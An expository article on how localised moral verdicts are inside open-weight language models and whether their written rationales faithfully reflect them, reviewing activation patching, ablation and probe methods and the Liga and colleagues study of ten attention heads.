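# Moral verdicts in language models: how localised their circuits are, and whether the models' rationales reflect them

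## The two questions and the methods used to answer them

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" as an example. A model may give a verdict by putting more probability on "justified" than on "wrong" as the next word. If asked why, it will write a few sentences of rationale, perhaps saying that a child's life matters more than a pharmacy's stock. The first question is whether the verdict comes from a small set of parts that a researcher can identify or from the network at large. The second is whether the rationale comes from the process that produced the verdict, or whether the model wrote it because similar reasons tend to accompany similar verdicts in its training text.

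Finding out how localised a verdict's circuit is does not settle whether the model's rationale reflects that circuit, or vice versa. Suppose ten components account for nearly all of the verdict "wrong", and they respond only to the word "stealing". If the rationale describes weighing the child's life against the pharmacist's rights and deciding for the pharmacist, it is inaccurate even though the circuit is localised, because no such weighing took place. Now suppose thousands of components each contribute a little to the verdict "justified", and nearly all of those contributions depend on the child being ill. A rationale that cites the illness is then accurate, even though the circuit is spread across the model.

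A chain of thought is a rationale written before the verdict, and it can shape the verdict because each new word depends on all the earlier ones. A post-hoc explanation is written after the verdict and can't have influenced it. The order alone doesn't determine whether a rationale is accurate. A model can write a chain of thought towards a conclusion that its first layers had already fixed, and a post-hoc explanation can still correctly report the reasons for the verdict.

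Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, so most use open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026. Many of these are available both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

### Inside the model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state (many papers call it the residual stream), and it passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, which is how "dying" can affect what the model holds at "morally". Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time and transform what is already there. Both add their output to the hidden state, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from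 the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a sum:

final hidden state = starting vector + Σ over layers (attention output + feed-forward output)

The model converts the last token's final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the hidden state is a sum, a researcher can replace one attention head's contribution and keep the others, although later layers will then compute from the altered state. Even Llama-3.2-1B, a small model by current standards, has 512 attention heads.

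A circuit is a set of model components that together produce a behaviour, along with the information they read and write. In the best-known example, which does not involve morality, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It found 26 attention heads that produce most of this behaviour. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some turn attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the name that remains. It helped that the task has a rule one can write down in advance. Because moral verdicts have no such rule, it is harder to say beforehand what a moral circuit should look like.

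### Patching and the recovery score

Activation patching starts from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in a few words and call for opposite verdicts. For example, the clean prompt could be "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and the corrupt prompt "Stealing medicine for a quick profit is morally". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model the clean prompt and stores the activity of its components. In the second, the model gets the corrupt prompt. In the third, it gets the corrupt prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activity with the stored value from the clean run. If the answer moves towards the clean answer, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

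A common way to measure the answer is the logit difference, here the logit of "justified" minus the logit of "wrong". The recovery score places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

An R of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and an R of 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. For example, if the clean prompt scores 3.0 and the corrupt prompt scores −1.0, the denominator is 4.0.

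| Copied from the clean run (invented numbers) | Patched score | R |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Heads A and B together | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Head C | −1.6 | −0.15 |
| Final hidden state of the last token | 3.0 | 1.00 |

Heads A and B mostly carry the same information, so adding their separate scores would overstate their combined effect. Head C works against the correct answer, as do some heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which reliably work against the correct name. The high score in the last row doesn't show where the answer is computed, because the answer is read directly from that hidden state. Barez and colleagues also warn about pairs whose clean and corrupt scores are nearly equal. If those scores are 1.1 and 1.0, a patched run at 1.3 gives an R of 3, which reflects the weak contrast much more than the head's effect.

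Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying clean activity into a corrupt run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupt activity into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Suppose the model answers "justified" only when one head signals that somebody is dying and another signals that the medicine would help. Restoring only one signal doesn't restore the verdict, so the sufficiency test misses both heads, but corrupting either signal breaks the verdict, so the necessity test finds both. If either signal were enough by itself, the necessity test would miss both heads. Even a head that passes the sufficiency test still relies on the rest of the network, and its clean activity already contains whatever earlier layers passed on.

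Patching also cannot detect components that respond only to what the two prompts share. Both sentences above contain "stealing" and "morally", so a head that detects whether conduct is being judged would behave the same way on both and score about zero. The choice of corrupt prompt can also change the results considerably. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts either with random noise or by swapping in a similar word, and the peak effect in the feed-forward layers was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend swapping words, as minimal pairs do, because they suspect that noise puts the model into states it does not otherwise enter.

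### Removing a component

Mean-ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. If the verdict weakens, it depended on what that component supplied. Wang and colleagues prefer the average to zero because zero is arbitrary and later components may depend on the usual level of activity. Averaging removes information that varies across the reference set but keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because the task sentences all repeat a name and averaging over them would have kept that clue. For moral prompts, averaging over sentences that end in "morally" likewise leaves much of that word's influence in place.

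Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, but it can understate how much the behaviour depends on that component. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the name, backup heads that are normally inactive in the task took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a small drop in performance does not prove that a head played no part. Even a large drop may not be specific to moral judgement, since damaging a head that handles grammar would also hurt a moral verdict. Barez and colleagues therefore also ask for the effect on unrelated behaviours. Their test of whether a whole circuit is sufficient is to ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

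### Features, probes and steering

Single neurons are often awkward to study because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) repeats this explanation before linking learned features into "attribution graphs" of a model's steps. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many correspond to something a person can name.

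A feature that activates on moral prompts shows that some information is present. Researchers can get causal evidence by patching or ablating features, as they do with heads. Neither approach captures what the SAE fails to reconstruct, which is a serious gap for moral minimal pairs. Liga and colleagues measured how much of the difference between a pair's two hidden states survived reconstruction by 14 SAEs. The median was 0.04 on a scale where 1 means all of it.

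A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the act in the prompt harms someone. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a toy network that adds three digits. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two digits and another holds the sum of all three, but only the full-sum unit influences the output. A probe on the partial-sum unit succeeds perfectly, even though deleting that unit would not change any answer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews similar results from real models. When researchers removed the property that a probe had found, high probe accuracy did not guarantee a large drop in the model's performance.

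Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe detects and what affects a model's answers. They broke down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features and removed those features in groups while the model, under instructions to deceive, labelled factual statements "True" or "False". Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%, so the probe-only features did have some effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in vision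 models that count objects, where patching some middle-layer tokens changed the count although probes recovered little about the count from them. A layer can therefore contribute to a verdict even when a probe of that layer fails.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. If adding a "harm" direction changes "justified" to "wrong", that direction is in one sense sufficient to change the verdict. It may still play little part in the verdict when the model runs without steering. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but there may be other, undiscovered representations of refusal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a worse problem, an "interpretability illusion" in which patching along a direction changes the output even though the model does not use that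 direction for the computation.

### When a verdict counts as localised

Localisation is a matter of degree, because no verdict depends on one attention head alone and some components always contribute more than others. A verdict is more localised when a smaller share of the model's components produces it.

The most direct measure is the chosen heads' share of the total effect. The researcher patches every head in turn, adds up the sizes of all the effects, and calculates how much of the total comes from the chosen set. Liga and colleagues score the ten heads they located in each of 14 models this way. Ten heads out of 512 are about 2% of the heads, so they would carry about 2% of the effect if it were spread evenly. A set that carried 20% (an invented figure) would have ten times that share. But single effects overlap, as those of heads A and B did, so the share is useful for comparing heads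 and is not an exact measure of how much of the verdict depends on them. To avoid this problem, the researcher ablates all ten heads together and records how much of the gap between the two prompts of a pair disappears.

Both numbers need to be compared with the same measurement on random sets of equal size. Removing any ten heads may do some damage, so only the damage beyond what removing ten random heads causes is evidence for the chosen ten. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the 1% for random features is this kind of baseline, and the 6% for probe-only features would be hard to interpret without it.

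How localised a circuit looks also depends on what one counts. Wang and colleagues report that the 26 heads in their circuit make up 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each token position. If each head is counted once, they make up 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging size and performance together, but they don't say how large a circuit can be and still count as small. On their approach, a circuit that achieves 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is better than one that achieves 90% with 10%.

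### When a rationale counts as faithful

A faithful rationale reports the considerations and steps that produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. If a model answers "wrong" to every sentence that contains "stealing", "because the sentence contains the word stealing" is a faithful rationale, but hardly anyone would accept it as moral reasoning. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model can get an answer wrong and still describe accurately how it got there, so a faithful rationale doesn't require a correct verdict.

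Checking that a rationale agrees with the verdict is a much weaker test than checking that it reflects how the model reached the verdict. A model could always pick option A and then write good reasons for whatever that option is. Its reasons would always support its verdict, but if the two options were swapped, it would argue just as well for the opposite view.

Readers cannot tell from a rationale's text whether it reflects how the model reached its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who already understood the model would not need an explanation, so people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the more plausible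 highlights accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection to how the system decided.

A model's real reasons aren't known, so its rationales can't be checked against them directly, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) treats this as the central difficulty. Many tests therefore change something in the prompt and check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale accounts for it. In an opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, deleting a comma can change a verdict, and a model may give the same answer after the relevant words are removed because it falls back on background knowledge. I don't think these objections are fatal, but they do mean that one changed verdict proves little, and that an edit counts as evidence only if it changes verdicts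 more than meaningless edits do.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be faithful on every input, because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. They want faithfulness measured as a matter of degree, for each task and type of input. For example, a model's rationales might track its verdicts on theft quite closely but have little to do with its verdicts on euthanasia.

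## How much of a moral verdict a few attention heads carry

Liga and colleagues measured how much ten attention heads contribute to moral verdicts in 14 open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three sizes of Llama, one of Gemma and three of Qwen2.5. Removing the ten heads typically reduces a model's preference for the better of two acts by about a fifth, far more than removing ten random heads does. The models only completed sentences or picked an option, and none wrote a rationale. Even the instruction-tuned models received plain text without chat formatting.

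### Finding the ten heads

The search used 73 moral minimal pairs ending in "is morally". One pair contrasted "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" with the morally worse "Lying to save your public face is morally". The pairs covered 16 ethical domains and differed by as little as one token or as much as the whole context. For comparison, the researchers used 32 descriptive pairs ending in phrases like "is typically", including one about the weather in Paris in summer and in winter.

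Each moral sentence's score was the total probability of ten approving next words, such as "acceptable", "justified" and "right", minus the total probability of ten disapproving ones. Each descriptive pair had its own word lists, such as "warm" and "hot" against "cold" and "chilly". A pair counted for a model only if the better version scored higher, because otherwise the model had no preference to trace. Llama-3.2-1B met this condition for 62 of the 73 moral pairs.

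For each pair, the researchers ran the worse version with one head's output copied from the better version and recorded how far the score moved. They repeated this for every head, changing only one at a time. The smallest model has 512 heads, so the 62 moral pairs alone gave nearly 32,000 effects. For each head, they took the average size of its effects on the moral pairs and subtracted the average size on the descriptive pairs. The ten heads with the largest difference in each model are its located heads.

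The choice of ten heads is somewhat arbitrary. Ten is about 7% of the 144 attention heads in Gemma-2B, but only about 0.5% of the 1,920 in Qwen2.5-14B. The search also had a technical flaw, because the two versions had different numbers of tokens in 26 or 27 of the 73 pairs, depending on the model family. In those pairs, patching copied activity into the wrong positions after the edit. When the worse version was longer, patching never reached the last token, where the model gives its answer. Liga and colleagues corrected this in the pairs they later used for testing.

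### Why almost every head looked moral

One way to find moral heads is to test which heads have a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive pairs. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads pass this test, and the share ranges from 47% to 100% across the base models.

These numbers don't mean that most heads specialise in morality, because nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs, including heads that do nothing distinctive. In Llama-3.2-1B, the summed effect of all heads averaged 3.5 on the moral pairs and 1.6 on the descriptive pairs. A pilot experiment showed that moral content didn't cause this difference. Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about non-moral norms that had the same "is morally" ending and the same answer words, and the average effect was almost identical (a ratio of 1.03). The descriptive pairs must have had smaller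 effects because of their endings, their answer words or their being about things instead of conduct.

The correction is to compare shares of the total effect instead. If e(i,h) is the effect of head h on pair i, then

share(i,h) = |e(i,h)| / Σ over all heads h′ of |e(i,h′)|

The shares for each pair add up to 1, so a pair on which every effect is large no longer makes every head look important. Here is a model with only four heads:

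| Head (invented numbers) | Effect, moral pair | Effect, descriptive pair | Share, moral pair | Share, descriptive pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sum of sizes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four heads have larger raw effects on the moral pair, so all four would look moral on the naive test. Only head A also has a larger share of the total effect on that pair. Its raw effect is five times as large, but its share is only 2.5 times as large because the total effect has doubled.

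The formula ignores signs, so a head's share shows how much it affects the answer but not in which direction. Head C, for example, pushes the answer the wrong way and still gets 15% of the moral pair's total.

Using shares instead of raw effects reduced the number of heads that favour moral pairs to between 20 and 107 per model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the strongest head's effect on moral pairs was 4.6 times its effect on descriptive pairs, but its share was 2.4 times as large. In base Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio fell from 87 to 3.8. The strongest head kept a significant lead in 11 of the 14 models, all except base Gemma-2B and both versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

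However, the researchers chose the ten heads by raw effects and applied shares only afterwards. In 13 models, the ten heads' combined share was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on moral pairs as on descriptive pairs. In base Qwen2.5-3B it was only 0.7 times as large, so the selection rule did not pick heads that favour moral prompts in that model. The effects on descriptive pairs were very small there, which makes the model's ratios unreliable.

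### The ten heads against ten random heads

When a head is chosen for its high score on 73 pairs, part of that score may be luck, so Liga and colleagues tested the heads on new pairs. Anthropic's model Claude drafted these pairs, and five annotators who did not know the study's purpose checked them. Eighty moral pairs passed, including the pair "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". The two versions in each pair had the same number of tokens.

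The new score, S, used 14 words on each side:

S = P(14 positive words) − P(14 negative words)

The gap for a pair is S for the better version minus S for the worse version. Suppose a model puts 0.80 of its probability on positive words and 0.10 on negative ones after "comforting", so S is 0.70. After "mocking" it puts 0.25 on positive words and 0.55 on negative ones, so S is −0.30. The gap is then 1.00. The median gap over the 14 models was also 1.00 when the sentence ended in "is morally", and it was 0.71 when the sentence ended in just "is". Both prompts began with two sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. Without them, a model rarely continues "is" with a word of praise or blame.

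On these pairs, the located heads' share of the total single-head effects was 5.4 times that of ten random heads when the word "morally" was included and 4.4 times when it was not. In a model with 512 heads, that share would be roughly a tenth of the total. The effects are clearly concentrated in the located heads, but the other nine tenths still come from outside the set.

### Removing the ten heads

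Liga and colleagues then mean-ablated all ten heads at once, at every token except the first. This removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs with "morally" in the prompt and 18% without it. Ablating random sets of ten heads removed about 1% on average.

Individual models varied widely around this median. In 10 of the 14, ablating the located heads removed more of the gap than ablating any of the 20 random sets drawn for that model. A stricter comparison took the random heads from the same layers as the located ones, in case those layers were more sensitive. These sets removed a median of 3% of the gap with "morally" and 2% without it, and the located heads removed more than any of them in 10 and 8 models respectively. In base Gemma-2B and base Qwen2.5-3B, averaging the outputs of any ten heads could eliminate the gap, so ablation provides very little evidence about the located heads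 in those two models.

The result doesn't depend on the opening sentences about the beach and the tire. When the prompt was just the phrase followed by "is", removing the located heads still cut the gap by 24%, although the models put only 2 to 3% of their probability on the 28 answer words. When the prompt asked whether the act was good or bad, removing the heads cut the gap by 30%. Liga and colleagues measured both reductions in log-odds, which compare positive with negative words however little probability the two groups receive together.

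All the ablation experiments were exploratory. The researchers wrote down what they would measure before running each one, but the ablations were not among the main tests they had planned before any model saw the new pairs.

### Scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark

The ETHICS benchmark, a public set of moral test items, includes short first-person scenarios that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Liga and colleagues took 200 of each kind, all single sentences of 6 to 20 words. "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people" is acceptable, and "I smothered the crying baby in my arms" is unacceptable. The sentences aren't paired, so the researchers had no morally better version of a sentence to copy activity from. They could only remove heads and measure how much closer the two groups' average scores became.

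The experiment used three prompts, which ended in "This is morally", in "This is" or in the answer to a question about good and bad. Removing the located heads reduced the difference between the groups by a median of 39%, 39% and 37%, respectively, compared with 1 to 3% for random sets. The reduction was larger than for every random set in 13 of the 14 models with the first prompt and in 10 with each of the others. Three instruction-tuned models each had one prompt for which removing the located heads didn't reduce the difference at all.

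Despite the loss of nearly 40%, the models still mostly separated acceptable from unacceptable scenarios. When one of each was picked at random, the typical model gave the acceptable one the higher score about 90% of the time before the ablation and about 86% afterwards with the first prompt. The other two prompts gave drops from 89% to 84% and from 93% to 87%. The scores moved closer together, but their order stayed largely the same. This matters for localisation because a verdict of "wrong" can become less confident without turning into "acceptable".

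### When the model chooses between two options

Many moral tests for language models instead ask the model to read two options and answer "A" or "B". Liga and colleagues tried this format by presenting the two versions of each pair as options, followed by "I choose Option". Neither the prompt nor the answer contained a word like "good" or "wrong".

Models often favour one label regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They took the logit of A minus the logit of B with the better version as A, then subtracted the same difference measured with the better version as B. If the first value is 1.5 and the second is 0.5 (invented numbers), the gap is 1.0, which counts as a preference for the better version even though the model would answer "A" both times. The reported result, a positive gap for a median of 90% of pairs, is therefore weaker than choosing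 the better act in both orders.

Removing the located heads reduced the gap on moral pairs by a median of 24%, against 5% for random heads. The median is about as high as before, but the results varied much more between models. Removing the located heads reduced the gap more than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs, and in 7 on pairs about other norms. In two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing the located heads widened the gap.

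A control task kept the options and the labels but asked which option contained a given word. Removing the located heads had little effect there, with a median loss of 7% against 5% for random heads. But in base Gemma-2B and base Qwen2.5-3B, removing them also destroyed performance on the control, so their losses on the moral choice may have nothing to do with judging conduct. Setting these two aside leaves four of the six models, the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, which are the largest models the study used from each family. Base Llama-3.1-8B showed a much more convincing difference, losing 44% of the gap on the moral choice and 15% on the control.

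| Test on moral material | Median loss, located heads | Typical loss, random heads | Models where the located heads beat every random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with "morally" | 23% | 1% | 10 of 14 |
| Pairs, without "morally" | 18% | 1% | 10 of 14 |
| Pairs, phrase and "is" only | 24% | 3% | 13 of 14 |
| Pairs, question about good or bad | 30% | 3% | 11 of 14 |
| ETHICS, with "morally" | 39% | 1% | 13 of 14 |
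| ETHICS, without "morally" | 39% | 2% | 10 of 14 |
| ETHICS, question about good or bad | 37% | 3% | 10 of 14 |
| Choice between A and B | 24% | 5% | 6 of 14 |
| Control: which option contains a word | 7% | 5% | 3 of 14 |

Before running the A/B experiment, Liga and colleagues set two conditions for saying that the models need the heads. The heads had to beat every random set in more than half of the models, and they had to remove at least three times as much of the gap. The heads met only the second condition. A circuit found with one answer format may therefore matter less, or not at all, when the same model gives its verdict in another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to find moral heads using sentence completions and then use them to explain multiple-choice answers.

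### What the heads take in and pass on

An attention head distributes its attention over the tokens of the prompt, which gives some idea of where it gets its information. At the last token, the located heads gave a median of 28% of their attention to "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head. When the prompt didn't include "morally", they gave 19% to "is", compared with 8% for the average head. They also gave about twice as much attention as the average head to the words that differ between the two versions, such as "comforting" and "mocking", but this was only 4% of their attention with "morally" and 9% without it. The average head puts more than half of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which usually has little to do with the content.

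Attention weights show where a head's information comes from but not how much each part of it affects the answer, so Liga and colleagues also estimated which incoming signals affect the heads. About 30 to 40% of the signal arrived at the changed words, and the rest was divided mainly between the remainder of the phrase and the ending. The heads seem to combine information about the act with a cue that an evaluation is expected, but the researchers say they can't tell exactly what a head computes.

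The located heads add almost nothing to the answer directly. The final hidden state is the sum of the components' outputs, so one can calculate how much each component directly raises the scores of the positive words relative to the negative ones. Together, the ten located heads accounted for a median of 2.2% of the total with "morally" and 1.4% without it. Typically, at most one of them was among the ten heads with the largest direct contributions.

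If removing the heads reduces the preference by 23% and their direct contribution is about 2%, most of their influence must pass through later components, which turn the heads' output into a preference for "right" or "wrong". A full account of the circuit would have to include those components too.

### Where the rest of the verdict comes from

With "morally" in the prompt, about three quarters of the preference remains after the ablation. Some of it comes from other heads. When Liga and colleagues removed the ten heads with the largest average share on the original moral pairs, the median loss was 41%. Unlike the located heads, these ten did not have to affect moral pairs more than descriptive ones, so they could include heads with large effects on everything. Ten heads can therefore carry considerably more of a verdict than the main result suggests, but part of the 41% may come from damage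 to abilities the model needs for any sentence.

There is also no sign that the circuit ends at ten heads. Removing the top located head reduced the preference by about 2%, removing the first five reduced it by about 10%, and removing all ten reduced it by 23%, so the loss grew at least in proportion to the number of heads removed. If the circuit had a sharp boundary somewhere below ten, removing the last few heads should have added very little to the loss.

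Feed-forward layers are the second candidate. They supplied a median of 73% of the direct contribution to the answer, while all attention heads together supplied a median of 33% (the two medians come from different models, so they need not add up to 100%). A late feed-forward layer works on a hidden state to which many heads have already contributed, so the same influence can count as direct for the layer and indirect for a head. The 73% therefore doesn't mean that feed-forward layers produce three quarters of the verdict independently of the heads.

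Other components may also have compensated for the missing heads, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, in which case the 23% is too low. Testing this would require measuring whether other heads contribute more once the ten are removed. The ablation results give only the size of the remaining gap, so they can't distinguish compensation from the contribution of parts of the circuit that were active all along.

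Keeping the ten heads and averaging out all the others would help assess all three possibilities, but this study didn't include that test. Given the losses above, the ten heads alone would probably not produce much of a verdict. Adding heads until the preference returned to, say, 80% of its normal size would give a better estimate of how many heads a moral verdict needs.

### How patching and ablation can mislead

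Selecting components and testing them on the same data inflates the results. Testing the located heads on new pairs avoids this, but heads chosen on moral sentences will still tend to have larger effects on other moral sentences, whether or not they respond to morality, because any two sets of sentences spread their effects over the heads somewhat differently. Liga and colleagues therefore also ran the selection in reverse, choosing heads on pairs about other norms, to measure the advantage that selection alone gives.

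Some heads are important for nearly any sentence, so the overlap in important heads between groups of sentences will always look remarkable when compared with randomly chosen heads. The researchers divided the original moral pairs into four groups by kind of edit and found that the most important heads overlapped across the groups far more than random heads would, with odds below 1 in 100,000 of this happening by chance. But the overlap was just as large when they divided the same pairs into four groups at random, so it had nothing to do with the kind of edit. Similarly, random groups of the descriptive pairs shared at least one of their top five heads in 99 to 100% of draws in Llama and Gemma.

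The scoring method can also change which components rank highest. S is a difference between probabilities, so it shrinks when a model puts little probability on the answer words. If the positive words get 0.60 and the negative words 0.30, S is 0.30. If they get 0.02 and 0.01, S is only 0.01, although the model favours the positive words two to one in both cases. A log-odds score would be the same for both. Removing the located heads reduced the preference by 28% with "morally" and 26% without it on log-odds, compared with 23% and 18% on S. The choice of tokens at which to ablate the heads matters even more. When Liga and colleagues ablated them only at the last token, the median loss on moral pairs fell to 7%.

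In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices affect which connections between components end up in a circuit, using GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. An automatic search usually adds up each connection's effects over all token positions before ranking it. A connection with an effect of +100 at one position and −100 at another therefore totals zero and drops out of the circuit, even though it matters a lot at both. Taking absolute values before adding avoids this. The two methods disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, whereas using a different sample of sentences with the same method changed only 3.9%.

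Haklay and colleagues also show that how localised a circuit looks can depend on whether it distinguishes between token positions. On a second task, in which the model completes a date so that a war ends after it began, they compared circuits that include a connection at all positions or none with circuits that can include it at only some positions. The second kind reproduced the model's behaviour about as well with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Neither of their tasks involves moral judgement, and their method estimates effects from gradients instead of patching each connection, but there is no obvious reason why moral circuits would be less sensitive to these decisions. Liga and colleagues calculate their shares from absolute values, so effects with opposite signs on different pairs can't cancel. But they patch each head at all positions at once, so a head that helps at one token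 and hurts at another can still look unimportant.

Patching can also point to a component that has little to do with the behaviour of interest. The largest single effect in the original search came from the first feed-forward layer, and patching this layer at every position restored 70 to 80% of the gap on the new pairs. The same layer also dominates when the test is run on sentences about the weather, so its large effect is not evidence of a localised moral verdict. The layer encodes which word the prompt contains. Replacing "mocking" with "comforting" there changes everything that follows, but the judgement still has to happen later.

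When Liga and colleagues traced which earlier components affect the heads in the original pairs, the results fell into two types, one with the same value for every layer and one with values that differed from layer to layer. Misaligned patching had created this difference, which could have been mistaken for two ways of processing moral sentences. In all 665 combinations of model and pair that they checked, the second type appeared exactly when the worse version had more tokens than the better one.

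Finally, several circuits can fit the same behaviour. If two heads carry the same information and later components need it from only one of them, a circuit with either head reproduces the verdict, and comparing its answers with the full model's can't show which circuit is right. To discover that the model contains both routes, researchers have to intervene on the two heads separately and together, and on the components outside each proposed circuit. With hundreds of heads, there are far too many combinations to test them all. The ten located heads are one group on which moral verdicts partly depend, but removing the ten heads with the largest shares does more damage.

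## Whether those heads serve morality or evaluation in general

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A head that changes the answer could be responding to any of these, and we can't tell which from prompts that combine all three. Liga and colleagues therefore considered three interpretations of the located heads.

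On the content reading, the heads respond to moral matters such as harm, fairness and honesty. On the conduct reading, they respond whenever a prompt measures someone's conduct against a norm, which could equally be a rule of good manners or of common sense. On the word reading, they respond to "morally" and would do so even after a phrase about the weather. The readings make different predictions about the heads' share of the total effect:

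| Reading | Moral pairs against pairs about other norms | Pairs about other norms against pairs without conduct to judge | When the prompt lacks "morally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Larger share on moral pairs | About equal | Same pattern |
| Conduct | Equal | Larger share on pairs about norms | Same pattern |
| Word | Equal | Equal | Share falls to that of random heads |

Whether these heads serve morality or evaluation in general also affects which rationales could be faithful. If the same heads contribute equally to verdicts on cruelty and on bad table manners, a rationale that cites a special moral duty doesn't describe anything distinctive in those heads.

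### The same question about people

Psychologists have long debated whether people have a separate faculty for moral judgement. Turiel and Banas (2020), in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, argue that children develop distinct systems of thought for morality, social convention and personal matters, where morality covers welfare, justice and rights. Researchers in this tradition test the distinction with questions such as whether a rule applies to everyone everywhere, and whether people justify it by harm, justice and rights or by local custom (*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, 2007). In early studies, people gave systematically different answers for typical moral violations than for typical conventional ones.

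Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, instead describe a general mechanism that stores norms of all kinds and motivates people to follow them. They leave open whether and how moral norms differ from the rest. Liga and colleagues group this account with Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgements are mostly intuitions. The dispute continues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* devotes eight sections to whether the distinction exists, what it consists in and how much it matters. Liga and colleagues use the distinction to build their controls but take no side, since how a language model is organised isn't evidence of how a human mind is organised.

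### Pairs that differ in the standard

To separate the readings, the researchers needed prompts of the same form that differ in what they are about. They ended up with 227 pairs of six kinds:

| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better / worse wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential (the agent's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
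| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic (how well someone makes or does something) | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (the quality of evidence or reasoning) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

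Liga and colleagues use "normative pairs" only for the 107 prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs, although moral standards are norms too. The moral and normative pairs have similar lengths and use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions. In both sets, the two versions in each pair differ by one to three tokens in similar places. If the located heads had a larger share on the moral pairs, sentence form would therefore be unlikely to explain it.

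Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing that the pairs belonged to groups. For each pair, they chose the better version and noted whether the phrase judged anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference concerned each of the five standards. A pair stayed in the study if at least four annotators agreed with the intended better version and the intended class (moral, some other norm or none), and if its median moral rating fitted that class. All 15 rejected pairs failed because of the class, and none because the annotators disagreed about which version was better.

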